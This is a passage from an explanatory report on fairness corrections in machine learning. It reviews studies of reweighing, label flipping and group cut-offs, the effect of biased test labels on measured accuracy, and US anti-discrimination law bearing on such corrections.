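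### Larger tests on census data

*ABCFair* (Defrance, Buyl and De Bie, 2024) repeated such comparisons on much larger datasets. It compared ten fairness methods on five prediction tasks drawn from the American Community Survey, with between 620,000 and 3.2 million people in each. Four of the methods change the training data, including label flipping, which alters labels directly, and prevalence sampling, which includes more or fewer cases from certain groups. These two methods work on the same principles as Kamiran and Calders's, though neither is identical to them.

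Each method ran with a neural network at several strengths, with five random splits of the data. Defrance and colleagues consider the survey's labels unbiased, though the data may have other biases, so accuracy against the recorded labels is a more reasonable measure here than in hiring.

They measured unfairness by comparing each group's rate of positive predictions with the overall rate:

violation = largest value, over all groups, of |group's rate / overall rate − 1|

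If the overall rate is 30 percent and the group furthest from it has a rate of 24 percent, the violation is 0.2. Defrance and colleagues set limits on the violation and looked for the most accurate version of each method that stayed within them.

The table shows accuracy in predicting who has public health insurance. Without correction, the network was 78.8 percent accurate. A dash means no version of the method met the limit. The comparison used either two broad groups, the groups within each attribute (sex, age and race) taken separately, or every combination of the three attributes, such as older Black women.

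| Groups compared | Largest violation allowed | Label flipping | Prevalence sampling | Separate cut-offs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two broad groups | 0.10 | 78.8% | 78.8% | 78.9% |
| Each attribute separately | 0.10 | – | – | 77.5% |
| Each attribute separately | 0.30 | – | – | 78.3% |
| Each attribute separately | 0.50 | 78.9% | 78.8% | 78.9% |
| Combinations of attributes | 0.50 | – | – | 78.3% |
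| Combinations of attributes | 0.75 | – | – | 78.8% |
| Combinations of attributes | 1.00 | 78.8% | 78.7% | 78.8% |

The two data corrections lost almost no accuracy wherever they met a limit. But for combinations of attributes, they could not meet even a limit of 0.75, which allows a group's rate to be 75 percent above the overall rate. Most of the methods that change the training process failed at the same limits. The one that succeeded, exponentiated gradient, was only 72.3 percent accurate.

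Intersecting groups are harder to treat fairly, partly because the measure depends on the worst-treated group, and dividing people more finely can reveal a worse-treated group but can't hide one. The groups are also smaller, so a network has fewer examples of each to learn from and chance affects the measured rates more.

Corrections to the data did even worse on equal opportunity, which they don't target directly. When each attribute was considered separately, the uncorrected network had a violation of 0.22, and neither label flipping nor prevalence sampling could reduce it to 0.20.

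The results also depend on whether the user needs decisions or scores. When Defrance and colleagues tested scores, one method that adds a fairness penalty during training met every limit on demographic parity and kept the original AUC of 81.2 percent. Separate cut-offs had an AUC below 70 percent because they turn the scores into yes-or-no decisions and lose most of the ranking. All these comparisons use recorded labels, and the methods placed in a different order when Defrance and colleagues used a dual-label dataset.

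### Are separate cut-offs better than correcting the data?

The cut-offs in the table came from software by Cruz and Hardt. In *Unprocessing Seven Years of Algorithmic Fairness* (2023), they recommend training the most accurate model possible, without regard to fairness, and then choosing a cut-off for each group. They argue that no other approach has a better trade-off between accuracy and fairness.

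Cruz and Hardt build on a theorem by Hardt and colleagues about equalized odds, which requires equal error rates across groups. If a model's scores are close to the true chances of a positive label, applying cut-offs to those scores is close to the best way to meet this requirement. Cruz and Hardt think that modern methods get close enough on tabular data (data in rows and columns). They did not test images or text, and other researchers have constructed cases where cut-offs are not the best choice.

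They also explain why earlier studies had often favoured more complicated methods. Some had compared a fairness method built on a strong model with cut-offs on a weaker one. Others had required cut-offs to equalize error rates exactly while allowing the rival method a small difference. Suppose a fairness method is 80 percent accurate with a 5-point difference in error rates, and cut-offs are 79 percent accurate with no difference. Neither is better on both measures, and the comparison doesn't show how accurate the cut-offs would be if they were also allowed a 5-point difference.

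Cruz and Hardt solve this with a step they call *unprocessing*. They take a model trained to be fair, keep its scores, and choose the cut-offs that give the highest accuracy with no fairness requirement. This shows how well the scores predict the labels. They can then compare different models' scores directly and set new cut-offs that bring every model to the same level of fairness.

Their experiment combined four ordinary learning algorithms with five fairness methods and tried 50 settings of each combination, for 1,000 models per test. They ran 11 such tests on six datasets, mostly with race as the sensitive attribute. In each test, they picked the single model with the most accurate scores and varied its cut-offs. At every level of fairness, the adjusted model was at least as accurate as the other models.

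This is strong evidence about equalized odds, but weaker evidence about the corrections this report covers. Cruz and Hardt tested two pre-processing methods, both of which change people's features, and did not test massaging, reweighing or preferential sampling. *ABCFair* provides some of the missing evidence. It found that cut-offs did at least as well as label flipping and prevalence sampling on demographic parity when the output was a decision.

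The result also depends on scoring against recorded labels. A model that predicts those labels very accurately has also learned the bias in them. In the earlier hiring example, where managers rejected half of the deserving women, the classifier with the fewest errors on the fair labels failed equalized odds on the recorded ones. A developer who chose cut-offs using Cruz and Hardt's method would have ruled out that classifier.

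The main practical objection to separate cut-offs is that they require the sensitive attribute for every decision. A bank would have to ask each loan applicant their ethnicity and use the answer, which may be unlawful in some settings. Defrance and colleagues add that collecting this information raises privacy concerns and is often infeasible.

In Kamiran and Calders's experiments on the census income data, results were very similar whether or not the classifier had access to a person's sex, probably because other columns, such as "husband" and "wife", reveal it. In data with fewer proxies, a classifier without access to the attribute has less information with which to treat the groups differently.

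### A case where cut-offs cost more

*Toward Fairness in Machine Learning Models for Predicting Treatment Retention* (Wang, Vivas-Valencia and colleagues, 2026) seems to contradict Cruz and Hardt. The study used records of 366,825 courses of outpatient medication for opioid addiction in the United States to predict which patients would drop out early and which would stay in treatment for more than 180 days. Clinics could use such predictions to decide who gets reminders, counselling or help with transport.

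The table gives the accuracy of their best model, a set of gradient-boosted decision trees, with Kamiran and Calders's reweighing and with separate cut-offs.

| Prediction | Groups | No correction | Reweighing | Separate cut-offs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Drops out early | Race | 62.6% | 62.5% | 62.4% |
| Drops out early | Age | 62.6% | 62.6% | 62.6% |
| Stays over 180 days | Race | 65.9% | 65.8% | 62.6% |
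| Stays over 180 days | Age | 65.9% | 65.4% | 61.4% |

Reweighing lowered accuracy by at most half a point, while cut-offs lowered it by more than 3 points on the second prediction. However, the software evidently did not choose the most accurate cut-offs. Only 38.65 percent of patients stayed over 180 days, so predicting that nobody would stay that long is 61.35 percent accurate and treats every group alike. With logistic regression, the cut-offs for age groups were only 57 percent accurate, so making that same prediction for everyone would have been both fairer and more accurate. The study shows that predictions can lose a lot of accuracy when a developer sets cut-offs badly, but it doesn't refute Cruz and Hardt's claim about the best cut-offs.

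### What makes the cost larger, and who bears it

The error rates that Wang and colleagues report imply that the uncorrected model flagged 70 percent of Black patients and 44 percent of white patients as likely to drop out. Reweighing cut this 26-point gap to 4 points. It lowered accuracy by only 0.1 points, while the formula for random changes gives a loss of about 1.5 points.

The correction lowered accuracy only slightly because the model was weak. The records contain little about what keeps a person in treatment, so many patients probably had scores close to the cut-off. This would also explain why the model exaggerated the recorded difference in dropout between Black patients (60 percent) and white patients (53 percent), since a small difference in scores can move many borderline patients across the cut-off. A correction will lower accuracy more when the features predict the recorded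 labels well, because fewer cases are borderline.

A small loss of overall accuracy can hide a large one within a group. The algebra of the trade-off shows why. If the number of positive predictions stays fixed, M people in each group change places, so:

change in a group's rate = reduction in gap × the other group's share of the data

A group that makes up a fifth of the data therefore undergoes four-fifths of the change in rates. In the opioid study, Black patients were 16 percent of patients, and their rate moved by 19 points while white patients' rate moved by 4. The table shows how this affected predictions of who would drop out.

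| | Black patients, before | Black patients, after reweighing | White patients, before | White patients, after reweighing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged as likely to drop out | 70% | 51% | 44% | 47% |
| Missed, among those who dropped out | 21% | 39% | 44% | 40% |
| Flagged, among those who did not | 57% | 37% | 30% | 34% |
| Accuracy | 64.5% | 61.6% | 62.3% | 62.7% |

Accuracy fell by almost 3 points for Black patients and rose slightly for white patients. After the correction, many fewer Black patients were wrongly flagged as likely to drop out, but the share of Black dropouts whom the model missed nearly doubled. The missed patients lose something valuable if a flag brings extra support, but the false alarms may matter more if it brings closer supervision or lowers staff's expectations.

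Age shows the same pattern. About a tenth of the patients were over 55, and the uncorrected model identified 67 percent of those in this group who stayed in treatment for more than 180 days. After reweighing by age, the model identified only 28 percent. Accuracy fell by about 4 points for this group but only half a point overall.

Some of the predictions counted as additional errors might be correct if the clinics' records are biased. In the simulations by Ionescu and colleagues, the labels are correct, so any errors are real. The simulations vary the size of the groups, and the table shows how reweighing affected the group with the higher base rate when the classifier was a logistic regression.

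| Base rate in this group and the other | Group's share of the data | Change in log-odds | Rise in share of positives missed | Additional misses per 10,000 members |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 13.5% and 10% | 20% | −0.26 | 6.1 points | 82 |
| 13.5% and 10% | 50% | −0.16 | 3.6 points | 48 |
| 10% and 7% | 50% | −0.18 | 5.3 points | 53 |
| 10% and 7% | 80% | −0.07 | 2.0 points | 20 |

When the group made up a fifth of the data, a member was about four times as likely to become an additional missed case as when the group made up four-fifths. With the other classifiers, the share of positives missed rose by 3.9 to 6.2 percentage points when the group was a minority and by 1.4 to 2.3 points when it was a majority. Overall accuracy again hardly changed.

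Ionescu and colleagues therefore advise developers to check each group's size and base rate, and its error rates before and after reweighing. If the aim is to equalize missed cases, they suggest setting cut-offs to do so, though they did not test this.

The two middle rows of the table show that group size isn't the only influence. Each group makes up half the data and their log-odds changed by similar amounts, but the share of positives missed rose by 5.3 points in one and 3.6 in the other. Ionescu and colleagues attribute the difference to how many of a group's positive cases lie near the cut-off, where a small change in score can turn a correct prediction into a missed case.

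## Does the loss remain when predictions are scored against less biased labels?

Scoring predictions against biased labels counts some good decisions as errors, such as accepting a woman whom a manager wrongly rejected. Some of the apparent loss of accuracy from correcting training labels may therefore come from bias in the test labels.

An invented example with five applicants shows how much the two measures of accuracy can differ. The ordinary classifier reproduces the decisions of a manager who was biased against women, and the corrected classifier is more likely to accept women.

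| Applicant | Fair label | Recorded label | Ordinary classifier | Corrected classifier |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First man | Accept | Accept | Accept | Accept |
| Second man | Reject | Reject | Reject | Reject |
| First woman | Accept | Reject | Reject | Accept |
| Second woman | Accept | Reject | Reject | Accept |
| Third woman | Reject | Reject | Reject | Accept |

The correction lowers accuracy on the recorded labels from 100 percent to 40 percent, but raises accuracy on the fair labels from 60 percent to 80 percent. It changes three predictions. Two correct the manager's mistakes and the third is a new mistake, but all three count as errors when scored against the recorded labels.

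When there are only two labels, changing any prediction moves true accuracy and accuracy against the recorded labels in the same direction if the person's recorded label is right, and in opposite directions if it is wrong. The effect on true accuracy therefore depends on how many of the people whose predictions changed had a wrong label, and a developer who has only the recorded labels can't count them.

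### Simulations with known fair labels

Researchers can measure accuracy against both biased and fair labels if they create the bias themselves. *Unlocking Fairness* (Wick, Panda and Tristan, 2019) did this in two ways. In one, a program generated each person's features, group and fair label from scratch. The fair label was independent of the group, so both groups had the same base rate. The program then biased some of these labels, at a rate the researchers could vary.

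In the other, they started from COMPAS, a set of records of criminal defendants in one Florida county. They treated recorded reoffending as the fair labels and added a set of biased labels. They made this assumption for convenience. As they point out, people who reoffend without being caught appear in such records as not having reoffended.

They compared six classifiers.

| Classifier | Training labels | Correction |
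|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | Biased | None |
| Ideal | Fair | None |
| Random | Biased | None; it guesses labels in the same proportions as the biased data |
| Reweighing | Biased | Kamiran and Calders's weights |
| Penalty on training data | Biased | A penalty for a gap between groups in the training data |
| Semi-supervised | Biased | A penalty for a gap among extra people who have no labels |

The penalty in the last two is the square of a difference:

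penalty = (average score of the disadvantaged group − average score of the favoured group)²

The semi-supervised classifier can use data on people without labels because the penalty depends only on the classifier's own scores. For example, a firm might have a large file of applicants whom no manager has judged.

Wick and colleagues scored the predictions with F1, a measure that suits data in which one label is much more common than the other. For each label, F1 combines precision, the share of the classifier's predictions of that label that are correct, with recall, the share of people with that label whom the classifier identifies. They averaged the results over ten datasets.

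The fairer classifiers sometimes had a lower F1 than the ordinary one when scored against the biased labels, which is the familiar pattern. They had a higher F1 when scored against the fair labels, and their lead grew as the researchers added more label bias.

Equal base rates between groups make it possible for a correction to improve accuracy, but they don't guarantee it. A classifier that guesses at random, for example, treats the groups alike but is inaccurate.

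Wick and colleagues also tested the corrections without that assumption, using the COMPAS data, where the groups have different base rates. For the main test, they had left some people out of the test set to make the rates equal. When they kept the original difference and label bias was low, the corrections lowered F1 even on the fair labels, because they removed a difference that those labels contained. Once there was enough label bias, the corrections raised F1.

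### When people are missing from the data

In another experiment, Wick and colleagues held label bias at 20 percent and added selection bias to the training data, but not the test data, by making positive cases rarer in the disadvantaged group. The ordinary classifier became unfair to the disadvantaged group, while reweighing and the penalty on training data overcompensated and became unfair to the favoured group. All three lost accuracy, even on the biased labels. The semi-supervised classifier stayed close to equal treatment and was more accurate than the ordinary one, because its extra data had no selection bias.

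Favier and colleagues explain why the two experiments differ. Label bias doesn't change the mix of people, so closing a classifier's gap in the biased data also closes it in the fair world. Selection bias does change the mix, so forcing the gap to zero overcorrects, as it did in the earlier hiring example.

They also explain why the ordinary classifier's F1 on the biased labels fell and then rose again as label bias increased. Moderate bias makes these labels harder to predict, but under extreme bias they become easy because a person's group is enough to predict the label. A developer who scored the classifier only on these labels would see its performance improve as it began to predict from group alone.

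In the published NeurIPS reviews of *Unlocking Fairness* (2019), one referee objected that all the experiments used synthetic data. The final version includes the COMPAS dataset, but the bias in it is still simulated. Another referee noted that the datasets were small, that the comparison included only one existing fairness method, and that earlier researchers had already tested fairness methods on simulated label bias. This referee also suspected that the paper was arguing against a view researchers didn't really hold, since many already knew that the trade-off they reported was between fairness and accuracy on biased labels. After reading the authors' reply, the referee accepted that confusion about this might be more common than expected, and changed the paper's score.

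Favier and colleagues ran simulations with equal base rates and increasing amounts of either label or selection bias. They trained each method on biased data, tested it on fair data and averaged ten runs. Adversarial debiasing worked best against label bias. It trains a classifier alongside a second model that predicts each person's group from the classifier's output. It did worse against selection bias and ended up favouring one group.

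Reweighing did poorly in both cases. Favier and colleagues had expected this for label bias but not for selection bias, where they suspect the random forests were the cause. Their result is therefore a reason for caution about using reweighing with random forests, but it doesn't disprove the theory behind the weights.

The disparate impact remover, which adjusts each feature separately so that the groups look alike on it, continued to perform well as the bias increased. Favier and colleagues think this may be because their program also generated each feature separately. Real features are usually related (a person's age, experience and salary tend to rise together), so the simulation may have made the method look better than it would on real data.

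### Adding bias to real records

A compromise is to use real records and simulate only the bias. In *No evaluation without fair representation*, Legast, Calders and Fouss (2026) did this with four datasets of 532 to 7,632 people, made from the records of Portuguese school pupils and of students at the Open University, a British distance-learning institution. They chose these records because male and female students had similar pass rates. The largest gap was 5.7 percentage points, in the school data.

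They treated the original results as fair and created label bias by marking down boys or men:

biased score = original score − bias × half the range of scores + random noise

If grades run from 0 to 20 and the bias is 0.2, every boy loses 2 points before noise is added. With a pass mark of 10, boys who scored 10 or 11 fail, while a boy who scored 15 still passes. This bias mainly affects borderline pupils, as Kamiran and Calders assumed prejudice would. A random flip, by contrast, can change even the best pupil's label.

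Legast and colleagues trained three kinds of classifier, with and without eight correction methods, and scored each on a fair and a biased version of the same test set. They found no trade-off between fairness and accuracy on the fair version. How well each correction worked depended on the type of bias in the training data.

They also found that label bias in the test set distorted accuracy and equalized odds, which compare predictions with labels, but not the demographic parity gap, which depends only on the predictions. Selection bias distorted every measure they tried, though usually by less.

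The direction of the error depended on who was missing. In one scenario, weaker boys were the most likely to drop out of the data, just as women with modest qualifications may be less likely than similar men to apply for a job in a male-dominated field. The remaining boys were stronger than average, so the classifiers' gaps looked smaller than they were. In another scenario, the researchers removed boys who had passed and girls who had failed, which made the gaps look larger than they were.

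This is better evidence than a fully simulated dataset would give, because the relationships between pupils' features and their results are real. But Legast and colleagues picked records in which the groups had almost the same pass rate, so closing the gap could hardly conflict with the fair labels. The experiment shows that the trade-off can disappear when fair base rates are nearly equal, but not how often they are nearly equal.

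### A dataset with two labels for each pupil

Evidence is scarcest from datasets that have both fair and biased labels and in which people produced the bias. Defrance and colleagues listed eight comparisons of fairness methods, including their own, *ABCFair*. Only two used both kinds of label. One relied on synthetic data, and the other, *ABCFair*, used Lenders and Calders' dataset of 856 pupils, mentioned earlier.

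Lenders and Calders (2022), in *A New Benchmarking Dataset for Fair ML*, started from existing records of pupils' study habits, free time and exam results. They treated passing or failing the exam as the fair label, on the grounds that every pupil, unlike a rejected job applicant, had a chance to show what they could do. For the biased label, they asked people to predict each pupil's grade from limited information. They expected the stereotype that boys are lazier and less mature to bias these predictions against boys, and a pilot study confirmed this. In the main study, they primed participants to rely on the stereotype.

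Two corrected classifiers may have the same gap between groups but accept different people, and the gap doesn't show which classifier is more accurate. Lenders and Calders wanted the data to make that comparison possible. With both labels, a researcher can train each classifier on the biased predictions and count how many exam results it gets right. Lenders and Calders used the data to test massaging and situation testing. Legast and colleagues report that in these first experiments some methods did well on the biased labels and less well on the fair ones.

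Defrance and colleagues repeated the test with more methods. They trained a neural network on the biased predictions with each method at several strengths, and averaged the results over five random splits of the pupils. Stronger corrections lowered accuracy when it was measured against the biased predictions, but raised it when it was measured against exam results.

The ranking of the methods also changed, and those that offered the better trade-off on the biased labels did worse on the exam results. This makes sense if a method can keep its accuracy on biased labels by keeping some of the bias. A developer who followed the usual advice and chose the method that lost the least measured accuracy would have chosen one of the worse methods.

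*ProbLog4Fairness* reports a similar reversal on the same pupils. The rival corrections seemed to perform better on the biased labels, but the paper's method predicted the exam results better. However, the researchers assumed they knew the probability of bias, which gave their method an advantage.

These studies share one small dataset of 856 pupils, so they don't confirm each other as studies of independent samples would. If a fifth of the pupils form the test set and a classifier labels about 80 percent of them correctly, its accuracy has a margin of error of about 6 points. Testing all the methods on the same pupils makes the comparison between them more precise, and repeating the split helps a little, but neither removes the uncertainty that comes from having so few pupils.

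The predicted grades and exam results also differ for reasons other than bias, because someone who predicts a grade from a short description will make many mistakes about girls and boys alike. And since the researchers encouraged the stereotype, the bias may be stronger or simpler than that of a teacher or recruiter who has met the person they are judging.

Defrance and colleagues acknowledge that the exam results probably contain some bias too. If boys learned less because teachers expected less of them, the results understate what boys could have achieved, and even a classifier that predicted every result correctly would reproduce that disadvantage. If the exam itself favoured boys, scoring against its results would make a correction that helps boys look better than it is. The data can therefore show only that a correction moves predictions closer to exam results.

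### When the measured gap shrinks and the true gap grows

Biased test labels can mislead a developer about fairness as well as accuracy. *Towards Fairness under Label Bias in Image Segmentation* (Parikh, Frank and colleagues, 2026) studied models that mark which pixels of an image belong to an object, such as a tumour in a medical scan. The labels are outlines drawn by people, and if annotators draw tighter outlines for one group, the model learns to do the same.

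They tested this on 30,000 photographs of faces. They left the men's outlines unchanged and shrank some of the women's, then trained models on these outlines. To score a model's outline, they divided the area it shared with the reference outline by the total area the two covered. The gap is the men's average score minus the women's.

| Women's outlines shrunk | Gap measured on the biased outlines | True gap |
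|---|---|---|
| 50% | 11.4 points | 5.5 points |
| 75% | 10.0 points | 17.0 points |

A developer with only the biased outlines would think the second model was slightly fairer, but its true gap was three times as large. The likely reason is that the second model had learned to draw women's outlines too small, so it agreed more often with references that had the same fault. Parikh and colleagues call this the biased ruler effect.

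Biased labels can also make a model look more unfair than it is. When half of the women's outlines were enlarged instead, the measured gap was 8.28 points, but the true gap was 1.65. A developer therefore can't correct for the effect by assuming that biased labels always hide unfairness.

Parikh and colleagues also tried to remove the bias, and one method both narrowed the true gap between the groups and raised the average true score. When half of the women's outlines were shrunk, penalizing differences between the groups during training left the true gap almost unchanged, at 5.6 to 5.8 points. Training a model to learn a separate drawing style for each group and use the men's style for everyone reduced the gap to 0.5 points and raised the average true score from 93.1 to 96.8 percent. When all of the women's outlines were shrunk, this method reduced the gap from 21.0 to 8.9 points and raised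 the score from 82.5 to 89.0 percent.

Fairness and true accuracy improved together because the method used the fact that the men's outlines were right. If both groups' outlines had been wrong, it would have reproduced the errors. It also works only if the correct way to label one group suits the other, which is more plausible for tracing the edge of a face than for deciding whom to hire.

### Is there a real trade-off?

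Cooper and Abrams (2021), in *Emergent Unfairness in Algorithmic Fairness-Accuracy Trade-Off Research*, argue that the usual trade-off between fairness and accuracy is circular. Researchers want fair classifiers because past decisions were unfair, but they measure accuracy by agreement with those decisions, so a classifier scores well partly by repeating the unfairness. On this view, the trade-off is unsurprising because it sets fairness against past unfairness. Cooper and Abrams also write that when a label is wrong, it can be correct to misclassify the person.

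They also object to the way researchers describe the result. Studies often refer to the "cost of fairness" but seldom to the "cost of accuracy", although the same curve shows how much accuracy is lost by increasing fairness and how much fairness is lost by increasing accuracy. The first phrase implies that fairness needs a justification and accuracy doesn't.

Poe and El Mestari (2023), in *The Flawed Foundations of Fair Machine Learning*, reply that a real trade-off exists wherever the groups differ in the population that a classifier is meant to describe. If 50 percent of one group and 30 percent of another will repay a loan, an accurate classifier will predict different repayment rates for them, and a classifier that predicts equal rates will get some people wrong. This difference between the groups doesn't come from how researchers describe the problem, so describing it differently can't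 remove the difference.

They accept that fairness and accuracy can agree when the label is independent of the group, but say that no correction is necessary in that case. In response to Wick and colleagues' results, they argue that a correction can raise accuracy only if the groups are equal in the population, or if the data was so unrepresentative that the correction improved it by chance. They see better data as the remedy for unrepresentative data.

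Neither reply addresses label bias. In Wick and colleagues' simulations, the fair labels were independent of the group but the recorded labels weren't, so an ordinary classifier learned a gap that didn't exist in the population. A correction was needed even though the groups were equal. Its success wasn't just luck, since Blum and Stangl's theorems give conditions under which a correction recovers the most accurate classifier. Better data would be preferable, but a firm can't ask an unbiased manager to judge its old applicants again.

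Cooper and Abrams's argument is also incomplete. They show that accuracy on biased labels is a poor measure, but not that fairness and accuracy agree when the labels are correct. In Wick and colleagues' test on the unaltered COMPAS data, the two did not agree, at least while label bias was low.

An example shows where the two sides disagree. Suppose 1,000 men and 1,000 women apply for a job, and managers accept 500 of the men and 300 of the women. The labels are correct for all the men and for the women who were accepted. One classifier copies all these decisions. Another closes the gap by accepting 200 more women, starting with any the managers wrongly rejected.

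| Women who deserve acceptance | Accuracy on recorded labels, before and after | Accuracy on fair labels, before and after |
|---|---|---|
| 500 | 100%, 90% | 90%, 100% |
| 400 | 100%, 90% | 95%, 95% |
| 300 | 100%, 90% | 100%, 90% |

Measured accuracy falls by 10 points in every row. True accuracy rises by 10 points if bias caused the whole gap, falls by 10 if bias caused none of it, and stays the same if bias caused exactly half. These figures are a best case, because they assume the correction finds every deserving woman first. A real correction would promote some of the wrong women, so closing the gap would improve true accuracy only if bias caused more than half of it. In the middle row, the best classifier would accept 400 women and leave a 10-point gap.

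The dispute is therefore over whether the recorded labels show what the classifier ought to predict. In Cooper and Abrams's main example, a bank had marked qualified Black applicants as likely defaulters and refused them loans, so the label is a past decision, which could be wrong. Poe and El Mestari have in mind a lender that wants to predict default itself. Its label records an event, so a label of "default" is correct if the borrower defaulted.

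Poe and El Mestari also question appeals to a truth behind the records. They criticise theories that contrast observed facts, such as a loan default, with ideal qualities nobody can observe, such as creditworthiness. If researchers can't observe a quality, they can assume whatever they like about how it varies between groups. This criticism is fair for studies that simply assume equal base rates, but it applies less to the school data, where the better label is an exam result that anyone can look up.

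Poe and El Mestari applied several corrections to three synthetic datasets and measured how much each changed the data. The changes were often large, but they count as a loss of accuracy only if the original data was right, which they assumed. Their experiment therefore doesn't settle whether the loss remains when predictions are scored against less biased labels.

Both sides can be right about the same case, as with the American health-care algorithm. Its label was the cost of care, so the model scored as more accurate when it underrated Black patients' illness. The groups still differed under the better label, because Black patients were sicker on average. A model that had to select both groups at the same rate would therefore have passed over some of the sickest people.

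## Is it lawful to change labels or weights by group?

A firm that uses a hiring model trained on its managers' biased decisions may be discriminating unlawfully against women. To correct the training data, the firm has to use people's sex to decide whose labels or weights to change, and a man it then rejects may complain that it treated him worse for being a man. Women and men can both bring such claims under American and European law. Neither the US Supreme Court nor the EU's Court of Justice has decided whether relabelling or reweighting training data is itself discrimination, so lawyers have to argue from cases about exams, quotas and hiring rules.

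### Two kinds of discrimination in American law

*Disparate treatment* means treating someone worse because of a protected characteristic such as race or sex. *Disparate impact* means using a rule that looks neutral but puts one group at a disadvantage without a good enough reason, whether or not anyone intended it. The Supreme Court recognised disparate impact in *Griggs v. Duke Power Co.* (1971). Duke Power had required a high-school diploma and certain test scores for its better jobs. These requirements excluded far more Black than white workers, and the company couldn't show that they were related to job performance.

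In 1991 Congress wrote the disparate impact doctrine into Title VII, the main federal law against employment discrimination. An employer can defend a practice by showing that it is related to the job and necessary for the business. The employer still loses if it refused an alternative that would have worked as well with less effect on the affected group.

A model trained on biased records can lead to either claim. If it scores women lower because a column records their sex, that is disparate treatment. If the firm deleted the column and the model scores women lower through other features, the claim would usually be for disparate impact, because nobody chose those features in order to exclude women. The firm would then have to show that the scores are related to the job, and their agreement with the managers' past decisions would be poor evidence of that.

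Correcting the data exposes an employer to disparate-treatment claims from the group that the original labels favoured. In *Ames v. Ohio Department of Youth Services* (2025), the Supreme Court held that members of a majority group don't have to prove more than anyone else under Title VII. A man who says the correction caused his rejection therefore faces the same standard as a woman who says the original model caused hers.

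The law is clearest on separate cut-offs for different groups. Since 1991, Title VII has prohibited employers from adjusting scores on employment-related tests, using different cut-off scores or otherwise altering the results on the basis of race, colour, religion, sex or national origin. Group cut-offs did well in the accuracy comparisons, but an American employer probably cannot lawfully use them if a court would regard the model as a test. Title VII has no equivalent rule about the data used to build a test.

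### Ricci v. DeStefano

In 2003 the city of New Haven, Connecticut, gave 118 firefighters exams for promotion to lieutenant and captain. Of the 19 who scored high enough for immediate promotion, 17 were white, two were Hispanic and none were Black. The city feared a disparate-impact suit and threw out the results. A group of firefighters who had passed sued, and in *Ricci v. DeStefano* (2009) the Supreme Court ruled for them by five votes to four.

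The Court held that discarding the results because of their racial pattern was disparate treatment, and that fear of a lawsuit didn't excuse it. An employer may do this only if it has a "strong basis in evidence" that it would otherwise be liable for disparate impact. A large difference in pass rates wasn't enough. The city also needed strong evidence that the exams were unrelated to the job, or that it had turned down an equally valid alternative with less effect on Black candidates. But the Court added that, before giving a test, an employer may consider how to design it to offer people of every race a fair opportunity.

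The timing of a correction may therefore matter. If a firm reweights its old records and trains a model before it opens applications, no applicant has a score to lose, and the firm can describe the weights as part of designing the test. Suppose instead that the firm scores this year's applicants, sees that few women did well, changes the weights and scores the same people again. Some men would lose places they had won under the first model, much as the firefighters lost their promotions, and the firm would probably need strong evidence that the first model was unlawful.

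A demographic parity gap wouldn't be enough evidence by itself. The firm would have a better case if an independent panel had reassessed a sample of applicants and found that managers had wrongly rejected half of the deserving women. This is an argument by analogy from *Ricci*, which concerned exam results, not training data.

Legal scholars disagree about how far the analogy to *Ricci* goes. Barocas and Selbst (2016), in *Big Data's Disparate Impact*, see the case as a serious obstacle to correcting a model already in use. The employer would first need the strong basis in evidence, and employers often discover a disparate impact only when people complain. Kim (2017), in *Auditing Algorithms for Discrimination*, reads the case more narrowly. On this view, the city went wrong by taking away results that particular people had relied on, which an employer does not do when it audits a model and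 changes it for future applicants.

### Does it matter when a developer uses group membership?

The argument for treating training-time corrections differently from separate cut-offs starts with how each applicant is treated. If the cut-off is 25 percent for women and 50 percent for men, a woman and a man who both score 40 percent get different decisions because of their sex. A model trained on reweighted data without a column for sex gives a woman and a man the same decision if their applications are otherwise identical.

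This argument fails if the corrected model still takes sex as an input, which may be necessary when the best rule differs between groups. A developer who wants the legal benefit of correcting the data early also has to delete the sex column, which may reduce accuracy.

A model can favour a group through proxies even without the group column. Lipton, Chouldechova and McAuley (2018), in *Does mitigating ML's impact disparity require treatment disparity?*, simulated hiring data in which women tended to have longer hair and hair length was irrelevant to the job. A method that used sex only during training narrowed the hiring gap partly by rewarding long hair, which helped long-haired men and hurt short-haired women. They argue that openly treating the groups differently would be more accurate and fairer to individuals. This is persuasive as a policy argument, but an American employer who followed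 it could violate the ban on separate cut-offs.

The developer's purpose may matter more than the timing. Disparate treatment depends on why an employer acted, and anyone who triples the weight of accepted women does so because they are women. Bent (2020) argues in *Is Algorithmic Affirmative Action Legal?* that a fairness constraint based on race is probably disparate treatment, though an employer might defend it as lawful affirmative action. That defence has looked weaker since 2023, when the Supreme Court ruled against race-conscious admissions at Harvard and the University of North Carolina, although the ruling didn't concern employment.

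Kim replies in *Race-Aware Algorithms* (2022) that many uses of race in building a model need no such defence, because they only remove an unfairness and give nobody a preference. This reply is more convincing when a developer has evidence that managers rejected deserving women and corrects for that, because the developer can say the aim was to predict who deserves the job. That is harder to say if the developer closes the whole gap without asking what caused it, so the correction is more open to the charge of balancing the numbers.

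### What American agencies enforce

In April 2025, Executive Order 14281 made it federal policy to eliminate disparate-impact liability "in all contexts to the maximum degree possible" and directed agencies to give disparate-impact cases low priority. An executive order can change what agencies enforce, but it can't amend Title VII.

The Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC), which enforces Title VII, published guidance on diversity programs in March 2025, stressing that the law protects majority and minority workers alike. The Associated Press reported in September 2025 that an internal EEOC memo had told staff to close pending complaints based on disparate impact. Workers can still take such claims to court themselves. For an employer with a biased model, these changes make a federal enforcement case about the bias less likely, but a correction that favours one group can still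 be challenged as disparate treatment.

In credit, the government has changed the regulation as well as its priorities. The Equal Credit Opportunity Act (ECOA) prohibits lenders from discriminating on grounds such as race, sex and age. Regulation B, which implements the act, had recognised disparate impact since 1977 under the name "effects test". The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB), which now writes the regulation, reversed this in April 2026 with *Equal Credit Opportunity Act (Regulation B)* (2026). Under that rule, which took effect on 21 July 2026, ECOA doesn't authorise disparate-impact claims.

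The CFPB reasoned mainly from the wording of the act, which prohibits discrimination "on the basis of" certain characteristics and lacks the language about effects found in Title VII. It was also concerned that, to avoid disparate-impact suits, lenders might consider protected characteristics when designing their policies, as they would if they reweighted their training data by race.

Most of the roughly 64,500 public comments opposed the change. Some opponents argued that Congress had *Griggs* in mind when it passed the act, and that the CFPB had given no example of the lender behavior it feared. Others pointed out that intent is hard to prove in automated lending. If a model has learned bias from old loan decisions without anyone intending it, disparate treatment may be impossible to show.

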